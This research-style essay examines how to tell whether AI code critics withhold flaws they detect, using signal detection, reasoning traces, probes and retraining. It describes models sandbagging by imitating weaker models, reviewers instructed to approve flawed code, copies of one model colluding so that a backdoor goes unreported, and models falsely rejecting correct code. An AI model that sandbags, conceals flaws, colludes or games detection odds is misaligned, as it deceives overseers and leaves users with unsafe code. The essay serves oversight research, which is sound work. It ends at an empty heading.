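*H* is the share of flawed items the critic objects to, *F* is the share of sound items it objects to, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the critic tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the critic requires before it objects.

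In the worked example, the yes/no question has *H* = 80% and *F* = 20%, which gives *d′* = 1.68 and *c* = 0. Suppose the critic's open reviews name the flaw in 55% of flawed programs and raise false alarms on 5% of sound ones. Then *d′* is 1.77 and *c* is 0.76. The critic distinguishes flawed programs from sound ones about equally well in both cases, but it needs much stronger evidence to name a flaw in a review. If it answered the yes/no question cautiously enough to have a 5% false alarm rate, it would catch about 52% of the flaws, slightly fewer than in its reviews.

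On this reading, the flaws missing from the review are mostly weak suspicions. The critic withheld them in the broad sense, but it could not have reported them without raising many more false alarms. Applied to the same answers, the correction for guessing suggests that the critic clearly detected 20 flaws it could have reported with few extra false alarms.

Asking the critic for a probability instead of a yes or no helps decide between these readings. As *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out, each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold. A researcher can find the threshold at which the critic objects to 5% of sound programs and measure the share of flawed ones it catches. If it catches 75%, but the review caught 55% with the same false-alarm rate, a higher threshold for objecting can't explain the difference.

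### When a demanding prompt finds fault with everything

False alarms are a serious problem because many researchers get models to report flaws by asking for a more thorough check. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* measured how such prompts affect verdicts on correct code. It asked five models whether programs met their written requirements, using a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was "no".

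| Model and benchmark | Prompt | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MBPP | Verdict only | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 0% | 74.1% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | About 0% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | Verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 1.2% | 34.1% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% |

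On MBPP, asking GPT-4o to explain and fix its objections led it to catch the 19 buggy programs it had otherwise missed, but also to reject 267 more correct ones. On a test with only buggy programs, this would have looked like an improvement. In contrast, when asked for an explanation on HumanEval, Mistral Small 3.1 accepted more buggy programs and rejected fewer correct ones.

These figures also show where the correction for guessing fails. It puts GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP at 94% with the simplest prompt and about 100% with the most demanding one, because any critic that objects to every buggy program scores 100%, however much sound code it also rejects. The signal detection measure *d′* gives a more believable result. With the usual adjustment for a perfect score, it falls slightly, from about 2.1 to 1.9, so the demanding prompt made the model object more often but did not make it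 better at distinguishing buggy programs from sound ones.

Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code claimed a general logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that was not in the task. The researchers then ran both the original program and the proposed fix on tests, and overturned the rejection if the original worked just as well. On HumanEval, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, although a few buggy programs that passed the tests were also accepted.

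The models are fairly old. The labels depend on the benchmarks' own solutions, so a model that rejects a "correct" program may sometimes be reading an ambiguous requirement reasonably. But the result still makes any experiment without sound controls hard to interpret.

*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tested 15 models on programming problems with faulty premises, such as a missing definition or a misleading hint. GPT-4.1 pointed out the fault in 23% of the problems without being asked, and in 81% when told to check for errors. For o4-mini, the rates were 12% and 71%. These gaps are large, but the main scores don't include a false-alarm rate on sound problems, and the instruction may also have made the models search harder.

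Their comparison follows *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), which credits a model only if its answer identifies a specific flaw in the premises and explains it. This rule excludes vague objections, but a model can still name one real flaw among several imaginary ones. *PremiseSQL* (2026) found a related problem in database queries. When models were given stronger instructions to question the request, they silently filled in a missing premise less often, but more of their remaining failures came from reading too much into limited evidence.

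Models seem much less prone to false alarms when they object unprompted than when they are asked directly. In a control test with 400 pairs of recommendation requests, *RPCBench* found that models flagged 49.5% of the faulty requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones. Correcting for guessing would hardly change the 49.5% figure. The correction matters far more for direct questions, where the prompt suggests that something may be wrong.

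### The same work under different circumstances

Researchers can also change the circumstances while keeping the work and the question the same, as in the tests of self-attribution bias. They might tell the critic that its review will go to a beginner or to a security team, or that a bad verdict will delay a product.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to eight models, using code in three languages. It varied the author's reputation, the result of an earlier scan, and the wording of the task, such as asking the model to verify that code meets security standards or to identify threats. The wording had the largest average effect and the author's reputation the smallest. Recall and false alarms rose or fell together by nearly the same amount, which suggests that the context mostly changed how willing the models were to object. When alarming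 context changed a verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable", the model often failed to identify the actual vulnerability.

A critic that names the right flaw may still be objecting to nearly everything. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria and a set of reviews. Half the recommendations broke one criterion. The recommendations and reviews stayed the same, but the recommending assistant's account of its own checking varied from nothing to a detailed list of steps.

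At every level of detail, the models together rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations, and they named the broken criterion in 98% of those rejections. But the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of the good recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The two Claude models tested barely changed. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described considerably reduced the false alarms, so uncertainty about the evidence caused much of the suspicion.

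Warnings can have a similar side effect. In one experiment in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, models missed outdated citations when they had an incomplete record of which documents were current. When the prompt warned that the record might be incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the citations they had missed, so they had been able to recognise the problem. But they also went back to raising as many false alarms as they had without any record. The experiment used only 24 pairs, too few to distinguish small effects from chance.

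When *Context Over Content* (2026) told three judging models that their verdicts could lead to another model's retraining, shutdown or deployment, the judges became more lenient towards the same material in 58 of 72 comparisons. The researchers had expected the mention of deployment to make the judges stricter, but it also tended to make them more lenient. The judges had called some of the material unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, so they could evidently recognise the problem at least some of the time. The verdicts alone do not show whether they still recognised it when they were lenient.

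### Flaws that a critic finds only sometimes

A critic may give different answers to the same prompt by chance. Suppose it detects each of 100 bugs half the time and reports everything it detects. It will detect about 50 bugs when asked yes/no questions and report about 50 in a separate review, but only about 25 bugs will appear in both. A researcher who compares the answers program by program will find that the review left out half of the bugs detected through the yes/no questions, although the critic withheld nothing.

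Comparing the totals avoids this mistake, since both are 50, but as shown above, totals can hide real omissions. A better solution is to ask the yes/no question twice. Suppose the critic flags 60 bugs the first time and 48 of those again the second time, which is 80%. If its reviews report 36 of the original 60, or 60%, the withholding rate is

1 − 60%/80% = 25%,

instead of the 40% that a single comparison would give. (This assumes that the critic is as likely to detect a bug during a review as when it answers the question.) In the first example, repeating the question would recover only half of the bugs, exactly as the review did, and the estimate would correctly be zero.

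How much reports vary by chance depends on the kind of finding. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, models scanned the same code five times. If a model found a known vulnerability at all, it found it in all five scans 85% of the time. Only 14% of the models' other reports appeared every time, and about half appeared just once. Snyk's own scanner supplied the list of known vulnerabilities, so some of the other reports may also have been real.

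*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results across three attempts, though Gemini came close.

In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans with GPT-5-mini produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared every time and 55 only once. When a scan lacked a finding from another scan, 98% of the time the model had judged the same place in the code and dismissed it as a false positive. The variation therefore came mostly from the model's verdicts rather than its search. Some of those dismissals were no doubt correct, but dismissing a real bug could look like withholding to anyone who compared a single scan with the model's answer to a later question.

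The model behind a service can also change during an experiment. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models 30 mechanics problems, each in a sound version and a physically impossible one. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible versions in three runs. In another run with the same prompts, about a day after the first tests began, it rejected only 12. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed between 27 and 29 throughout.

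Yang and Wang can't tell whether the provider changed Opus 5 or whether its answers vary more than the first three runs suggested. A researcher who collected the reviews on one day and the direct answers on the next could easily mistake such a change for withholding. Mixing the two kinds of request in random order would reduce that risk.

### Evidence from a single reply

If a single reply both mentions a flaw and gives a verdict that ignores it, chance differences between runs can't explain the mismatch. The models Yang and Wang tested had to end every reply with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". One impossible problem described a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The other data implied that the beam's left end would rise by about 3.5 mm, but the problem also gave a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent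 with the rest of the problem, ignored it in the calculation and reported "solved".

In the first round of tests, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 gave the answer to a corrected problem. Six of those 11 mentioned the correction in a field for reasons in the final answer, and the other five mentioned it only in the surrounding text. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the flaw, but a program that read only the status would not detect it. Whether the model withheld the flaw depends on which part of the reply counts as the report.

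The same test separates these replies from ones in which the model had not recognised the flaw and so could not have withheld it. In those, Sonnet 5 often ran the right check but drew the wrong conclusion, for instance by taking the gauge reading as proof that the beam had stayed down. Haiku 4.5 mostly did not check at all. AI raters sorted the replies into these groups, and no human expert has confirmed their labels.

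LLM code reviewers also contradict themselves within a single reply. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found 147 replies in which Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdict and explanation disagreed. In 88% of them, Gemini accepted the program while describing a defect. GPT-4o usually did the opposite, rejecting programs that it defended in its explanation. But the count includes both correct and buggy programs, so some of the defects Gemini described did not exist.

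Changing the answer format can remove much of the mismatch between what a model notices and what it reports. Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the models to check for defects. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 then each rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 and 9 respectively. However, Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the sound problems (19, down from 24) and rejected two of them.

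Opus 5 had stated the flaw in all of its earlier misses, so the new format may mainly have changed what it reported. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so the format may also have prompted a check that it would otherwise have skipped.

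## Testing withholding with reasoning traces, internal signals and retraining

A direct question may prompt a check the critic never made during its review. Researchers with more access to the model can study the review run itself, by reading the reasoning the critic wrote before its answer (its trace) or by recording the numbers it computed while processing the code. They can also retrain the critic to report more and see how quickly its reviews improve.

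### A bug in the trace but not in the review

Suppose the critic's trace for the path function includes the sentence "`/safedir-old` also passes this test", but its review mentions only the error messages. The critic stated the flaw in its trace and left it out of the review in the same run. This is the most direct evidence of withholding, as long as the critic doesn't write the same sentence about the repaired copy.

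*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* describes a similar case outside code review. A maths problem contained two conflicting facts, that Maria used "1/4 of a skein" and that she used "182 yards". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 returned to the conflict several times in its trace, with remarks such as "Wait, let me check again". Its final answer did not mention the conflict, so a user who read only the answer would not know the problem was faulty.

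Few studies count such cases. In *RPCBench*, as described above, models left out 26.9% of the faulty premises they had detected in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a higher rate for a different kind of omission, in which models don't acknowledge that a hint in the prompt influenced their answer. Models acknowledged the hint in 87.8% of their traces but only 32.8% of their answers, and in 0.5% of cases they acknowledged it only in the answer. This implies that when the trace acknowledged the hint, the answer left it out about 63% of the time.

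That rate may not carry over to critics. The study searched for keywords, so a passing mention could count as an acknowledgement. A question also gives little sign that the user wants to hear about a hint, whereas someone who asks for a review clearly wants to hear about bugs.

### Bugs that a critic considers and rejects

A critic may mention the prefix bug in its reasoning trace but leave it out of its review. If the trace continues "so this is a real hole", the critic accepted the finding and omitted it. If it continues "but nobody will create that directory, so it isn't worth raising", the critic accepted the finding but its threshold for reporting was too high.

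The critic might instead write "but the path is absolute by now, so this is fine". This is wrong because making a path absolute does nothing about a directory with a similar name, but the critic still ended the run believing the code was safe. An instruction to report everything would probably help in the first two cases but not in this one, where the critic needs to reason better. Such a bug counts as withheld only if the critic still tells the two copies apart.

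Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in their graders' reasoning about mathematical solutions. In an example of "Blind Endorsement", the grader solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and never examined the scrambled order of the student's steps. In an example of "Forced Rationalization", the grader noticed that the steps were in reverse order and then invented a justification for full marks. Only the second failure resembles a critic considering a bug and rejecting it.

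Yang and Wang classified missed engineering flaws as *noted*, *misjudged* or *unexamined*. They applied these categories to visible replies, but the categories would also suit reasoning traces well. Two AI coders that were not shown which model had written each reply agreed closely on 232 misses, at 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The newest models usually corrected the problem in misses classed as "noted", but Claude Opus 4.8 did not do so in five of its eight. In those five, it calculated results for a state that could not exist, such as the forces left in a beam after a load that would have made the beam collapse.

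Long traces are harder to classify because models try out ideas and abandon them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), raters checking traces for errors disagreed most about this exploratory reasoning. Of 24 traces that contained an error but ended in a correct answer, only two had a substantive failure in the argument for that answer. A suspicion halfway through a trace may not be the critic's final view, so searching for the first mention of a bug will overcount withheld bugs.

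### When the trace does not mention the bug

A trace that doesn't mention the bug proves much less, because models can use information they never write down. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, models recovered from inserted mistakes without mentioning them. They might have ignored the corrupted reasoning and solved the problem again, so the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. Some models, especially the larger ones, still answered correctly, so they must have corrected the mistake outside the written trace.

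A critic could detect a simple bug in the same way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold before anyone can rely on traces for monitoring. One is that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks. Recognising a bad `startswith()` test may be too simple for a strong model to need it.

The closest evidence from code concerns security vulnerabilities. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open reasoning models. Probes, and experiments that suppressed parts of the models' internal activity, gave evidence that the models represented relevant information and that it influenced their behaviour. But a monitor that also had the reference answer did no better on new cases than always guessing the more common outcome. In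 a second study, about answers swayed by an authority's hint, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A trace can therefore be useful to a monitor without anyone knowing how well it reflects the model's computation, and it can fail to be useful even when there is evidence about that computation.

Many researchers can't see the full trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic has a mode that returns a model's raw reasoning to developers, but OpenAI provides only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in its own console, but not through its API. If a summary doesn't mention the bug, the critic may still have named it in the full trace.

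### How to fit a probe

Researchers can also look for the bug in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a program is flawed. To build one, a researcher:

1. collects programs already known to be flawed or sound;
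2. runs the model on each program with the same prompt and records the activations at one layer, usually for the last token or averaged over the response, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) explains;
3. fits the classifier to these recordings;
4. tests it on programs that it has not seen.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which estimates

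*P*(flawed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each of them a weight and *b* is a constant. Fitting chooses *w* and *b* so that flawed programs get high probabilities and sound ones get low probabilities. The language model itself doesn't change. To look for withholding, the researcher would apply the finished probe to activations recorded during a review, then compare its output with what the critic wrote.

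In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) fitted such probes on 512 correct and 512 incorrect programs. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote solutions to programming problems and then judged their own work with a single "Yes" or "No". Tests determined which programs were correct. The models were mediocre judges, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%, where 50% is chance.

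The probes seemed to do much better. Within one programming language, their average AUROC was 0.88 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.86 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.76 and 0.70 for the probability each model gave to "Yes". Taken at face value, these results mean that both models had information about their programs' flaws that their verdicts did not convey.

However, much of this advantage comes from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the Qwen3-Coder probe's AUROC dropped to 0.55, barely better than guessing. Another probe, using Qwen3-Coder's activations from before it had written any code, still reached 0.89 across all problems. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports a similar 0.88 with a smaller Qwen model, and 0.84 after removing the linear effect of prompt length.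 No bug exists at that point, so these probes must be predicting that the model will fail rather than detecting errors in its code.

The result for gpt-oss is more promising. Its probe reached 0.77 even within a single problem, so some of its activations seem to carry information about the particular program. Campos and colleagues had made this reasoning model answer immediately, which may partly explain its poor verdicts. In a sample where it could reason first, its "Yes" probability improved from 0.68 to 0.73, still below the probes' scores.

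The probes lost most of their lead over the "Yes" probabilities when the researchers fitted them on one programming language and tested them on another. The probes' average fell to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss, while the "Yes" probabilities hardly changed, so the gpt-oss probe no longer had any real advantage. A probe fitted on ordinary Python bugs could therefore miss a vulnerability in Java that the critic does detect.

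To be useful for the path function, a probe trained on other kinds of flaw would have to assign the faulty copy a higher probability of being flawed than the repaired one. Success on a large mixed collection of programs isn't enough.

### Information that the critic may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the critic uses it or could put it into words. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe may partly learn the task itself, since it often has thousands of weights that can fit accidental patterns. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher fits the same kind of probe to arbitrary labels. If that probe also does well, success with the real labels means little. Even with good controls, the rest of the model's computation may be unable to decode what the probe decodes.

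Researchers can test whether the model uses some part of its activations by changing that part and seeing whether the output changes. Campos and colleagues copied a small part of the activations from the model's run on one program into its run on another, then checked whether the second verdict changed to match the first. At some layers of gpt-oss, this produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But when the programming language changed, a probe on this same part predicted whether the verdict was right no better than a probe on randomly chosen parts.

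The part of a critic's internal activity that controls its verdict can thus contain little information about whether the verdict is correct. A critic could hold information about a bug in one part of that activity while its verdict depends on another. Even if a researcher found a signal that changed the verdict, the critic might still be unable to explain the bug.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that models contain information their answers don't reveal. They fitted probes to four small models on ten sets of questions and found the strongest signal at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model's answers to trivia questions, a probe at those words had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last token and 0.66 for asking the model whether its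 answer was true.

Orgad and colleagues then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. For some types of question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, and it helped most where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They concluded that a model can encode the correct answer and still keep giving a wrong one. This resembles withholding, but the probe was trained on examples with known answers, so it may have used patterns that the model itself could not.

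The probes also transferred poorly. A probe fitted to one task rarely outperformed the model's ordinary output probabilities on another, except when the two tasks needed similar skills. Researchers therefore can't expect a probe fitted to trivia to recognise insecure code.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that such probes mainly respond to whether a model is recalling knowledge, not to whether the answer is true. When a wrong answer came from a strong but misleading association, the detection methods scored only about 0.48 to 0.69 on a LLaMA model. The prefix bug may be an error of this kind, since `startswith()` looks like a security check. If the critic associates it with safety, it has probably been fooled, and the probe would be correct to find no internal signal.

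Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that the signals come from two sources. One depends on how information flows from the question to the answer, and the other on the answer alone. If critics work similarly, a probe might respond to code that looks wrong without detecting whether it meets its requirements. Matched copies would help here too, because they can be equally tidy and differ only in whether they contain the bug.

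### Locking an ability and recovering it

Retraining tests whether the critic can turn what it detects into a report. The researcher might train it further on a few full reviews of loops that stop too early, then test it on file path bugs. If the critic starts to report path bugs, it could probably recognise and describe them already, because a few loop bugs can't teach a model much about file paths. If it needs thousands of examples of path bugs first, the training may have taught it about them.

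It is hard to know whether the test gives the right answer, because nobody can be sure what an ordinary model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

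One task was close to code review. GPT-4 broke working programs and explained what was wrong with them. The locked model then had to explain the fault, and its critique counted as correct if another model measured its meaning as close enough to that of GPT-4's explanation.

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples did little better than four. Training on GPT-4's explanations also improved the model's critiques quickly, but however many it trained on, the critiques never became as good as they were with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the model could not imitate those explanations well. When they trained it on critiques that the unlocked model had written, it recovered almost completely. A researcher who had trained the model only on GPT-4's explanations might wrongly conclude that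 it lacked part of the ability.

The recovered ability often spread beyond the examples. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and some transfer occurred even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from an area that had never been locked were not very effective. This suggests retraining a critic on examples of the kinds of flaw it tends to leave out, because examples of flaws it already reports may have little effect.

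Reinforcement learning, which gave the model no demonstrations and only rewarded it for correct answers, worked less reliably. It recovered most of the ability on coding and critiques, but only when the model's weak behaviour already produced correct answers often enough. Training cannot reward a critic for mentioning a certain bug if the critic never mentions it.

These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be with real withholding, because a password is a simple condition and the researchers had locked most of the models with a short round of extra training. In a toy task, models that had learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock. In the control experiments, training locked models on the weak model's own answers surprisingly improved their performance slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small gain after retraining may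 not come from the content of the examples.

### The auditing games

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by adding opponents. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. A blue team had to identify them without knowing how many there were. It had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also retrain the models.

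| Model | What the red team had built | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Underperforms only on hacking tasks | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, but switches languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
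| Yew | Honest copy of a small model | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The percentages it gave may exaggerate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for an accusation to win.

Cedar was hard to catch because it had learned to imitate a real weaker model rather than make obvious mistakes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it counted the trombones as one and answered 8 instead of 11. A critic trained the same way would write reviews that look like a less able reviewer's. The training also directly taught Cedar when to underperform, so it didn't need to reason about this in its trace.

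The blue team used deception probes, fitted to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to be honest from those when it was told to be dishonest. The probes correctly gave Cedar higher scores on many tasks, but Baobab's double negatives also set them off. The team noticed this but had no good way to correct for it. On Oak, the probes did not respond even when the team told the model to underperform, so the team rightly ignored them.

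Training on one correct demonstration per task worked best. It raised Cedar's performance above the level Cedar reached with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but later tests showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 points. Oak's trigger, a change in how the prompt indented its list of tools, raised that score by only 13 points. The retraining did more than restore the ability the red team had hidden, so the size of an improvement is a poor measure of how much a model was withholding.

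Retraining also improved honest models. Training on one demonstration raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team took this as a sign of sandbagging. A critic whose recall rises by 10 points after retraining may likewise have been performing slightly below its best for innocent reasons.

Transfer to other tasks was not a reliable sign of sandbagging. After training on a single science answer, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking tasks and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Oak showed almost no such transfer. Training on reasoning questions improved its reasoning by 7 points but did not improve its hacking, so the blue team became less suspicious of Oak even though it was sandbagging. An honest reference model gained 10 points on reasoning questions after training on one coding example.

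This weakens the inference from whether retraining transfers to new kinds of flaw. A critic that withholds only backdoors might learn to report all loop bugs and path bugs and still omit every backdoor. An honest critic might become more thorough on every kind of flaw after a few good examples. Transfer is still evidence that the critic could already detect the new flaws, but a failure to transfer does not show that it couldn't.

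After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the models' weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging more than the underlying ability. The models' best score with noise was on average 9% above their normal score on tasks where they sandbagged, but it was also 4% above normal on tasks where they were performing well. The effect was inconsistent.

These results come from ten models across two games and one blue team, which is too few to estimate any method's error rate reliably. The tasks also had clear right answers, whereas in an open review a critic can leave something out without giving a wrong answer.

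### Elicited or taught

There is also no sharp line between bringing out an ability and teaching it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations may give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds that accuracy can improve with more data in both cases, so a rising score alone doesn't distinguish them. The number of examples needed helps to tell them apart, since bringing out an existing ability may take very few, but there is no fixed number at which teaching begins.

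The critic in the earlier example reported 55 of 100 seeded flaws and appeared to detect 75 after a correction for guessing. Suppose a researcher trains it on eight full reviews of other kinds of flaw. If it then reports about 75 flaws and still raises false alarms on 5% of sound programs, it was probably withholding the additional 20 before. If false alarms rise to 25%, the training may only have made it report flaws on weaker evidence. If it reports 90, it has probably learned something or begun to search harder, much as Oak gained more from training than from its trigger.

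As a control, the researcher could train a second copy of the critic on eight reviews of the same length that contain only flaws the critic would have reported anyway. Any improvement in this copy would come from the extra training itself, so only the difference between the two copies would be evidence that the critic had been leaving flaws out.

The table below assumes that the probe has to tell faulty copies from repaired ones, and that the retraining test includes kinds of flaw not in the retraining examples.

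| Trace during the review | Probe | After a few examples of full reporting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts that the bug is real | Separates the copies | More flaws reported, few extra false alarms | The critic withheld a flaw that it could describe; the reason is still open |
| Critic considers the bug and rejects it | May separate the copies | Little change | Poor reasoning about the bug; withheld only if independent evidence shows detection |
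| No mention | Separates the copies | More flaws reported, including new kinds | The critic probably detected the flaw, and its trace was incomplete |
| No mention | Separates the copies | Little change | The critic can't use or express the information, or the examples were hard to imitate |
| No mention | Separates the copies | Improvement only on the kinds shown | Training taught those kinds, or the critic is still withholding the others |
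| No mention | Does not separate the copies | Little change until it has seen many examples | The critic probably did not detect the flaw, and training taught it |
| Any | Any | Reported flaws and false alarms rise together | A lower bar for reporting |

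## Would a critic stay silent on purpose?

A critic may leave out a flaw because its threshold for reporting is high, or it may do so deliberately because reporting the flaw would hinder an outcome it is pursuing. A better prompt can lower the threshold but may not change the critic's aim.

### What the argument assumes

Suppose someone put the flaw in the path function on purpose, and a critic reviews the function without mentioning it. The claim that the critic stayed silent deliberately rests on four premises:

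1. The critic recognises the flaw.
2. It favours an outcome in which the flaw passes.
3. It expects its silence to go unnoticed.
4. It acts on this consistently.

Recognition is the easiest premise to accept, since strong models catch most bugs in short programs when someone asks about them directly.

Whether a critic would have the preference is much more doubtful. It has one if what it reports depends on the report's consequences, even if it has no feelings about them. An attacker could create such a preference with an instruction, training could create it by accident, or a model might form it from what it reads about its situation.

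The expectation of going unnoticed has some basis, because ordinary critics miss flaws all the time. Suppose the critic gains *V* if the flaw passes and loses *K* if someone catches it hiding the flaw, which happens with probability *s*. Silence is then worthwhile when (1 − *s*)*V* > *sK*, or

*s* < *V*/(*V* + *K*).

If getting caught costs nine times what success is worth, the critic gains by staying silent as long as the risk is below 10%. The risk may well be that low, because a developer who finds the missed flaw will usually assume an honest mistake. (A model could also learn this pattern in training without calculating anything.)

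Consistency matters because developers can run a critic more than once. If a critic hid a backdoor in half of its runs, independently each time, three reviews would all omit it just one time in eight.

### When the critic is a copy of the author

A critic much weaker than the author model may miss a well-hidden backdoor. One as capable as the author can probably find it, but whatever led the author to insert the backdoor might also lead the critic not to report it. This is a particular concern when the critic is a copy of the author, because their training gave them the same inclinations.

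The copies would not need to exchange messages. If both favour the backdoor surviving, one can insert it and the other can leave it out of the review. Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) requires communication but includes indirect forms, such as observing another agent's past actions, so a critic that reads the other copy's code might qualify.

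The practical problem is that the two models' failures may coincide. The share of programs that have a backdoor and still get a silent review is

P(backdoor) × P(silence | backdoor).

In an invented example, the author puts a backdoor in 1% of its programs, and the critic misses 10% of the backdoors that researchers plant in tests. If the critic also misses 10% of the author's backdoors, one program in 1,000 gets through with a backdoor. If the same inclination that leads the author to add a backdoor always makes the critic stay silent about it, one program in 100 gets through with one. The researchers' test would not reveal the difference, because people, not a copy of the critic, wrote the backdoors in it.

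A critic may also be lenient toward its copy's code without pursuing a goal, because of self-attribution bias or a preference for familiar phrasing. So even if a critic clearly treated its copy's code differently from other code, that would not establish a motive.

### Critics told to let a flaw through

In some experiments on deliberate withholding, researchers told models to hide a flaw, and in others they only gave them a motive. The best evidence would be a model that hid a flaw without either.

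The easiest way to produce concealment is to instruct an AI to do it. Rose and colleagues simulated a set of group decisions in which two of four agents were instructed to steer the result and could plan in private first. Most of the scenarios are committee votes, but some involve sabotaging a code review.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) studied code review in more detail. Copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, acted as a board deciding whether to merge a proposed change. Each of the 36 scenarios contained a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check or a password written into the code. Some reviewers had a secret instruction to get the change approved. In 316 of 504 attempts (63%), every reviewer with the instruction voted to approve.

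This shows that a model will often go along with such an instruction, but 63% is not the rate at which colluders deliberately withheld a flaw. Success was measured by the colluders' own votes, whether or not the board merged the flawed code. Boards with no colluders also approved some of the changes, so some colluders may have voted for code they thought was sound. Mohsin and Rahman report no separate test of whether each reviewer had detected the flaw.

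In 52% of the code-review attempts, none of the colluders argued for approving the flawed change before the vote, so anyone reading the public discussion would have found no case for it. Many of these attempts probably failed, as most similar attempts did in the committee task.

Having a partner made little difference in the committee task. The instructed agents all voted for the target option in 41% of episodes when they had partners and a private channel, and in 43% when they believed they were acting alone. A critic told to let a flaw through may therefore not need encouragement from anyone else.

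Some agents had the same instruction but were also told that the choice was theirs. By a loose standard that counted either a private agreement or a vote for the target as joining, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Refusal also depends on the model. In Rose and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable collusion in three of the six families of new scenarios, because it refused or failed to carry out the plan.

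### What the collusion probes detected

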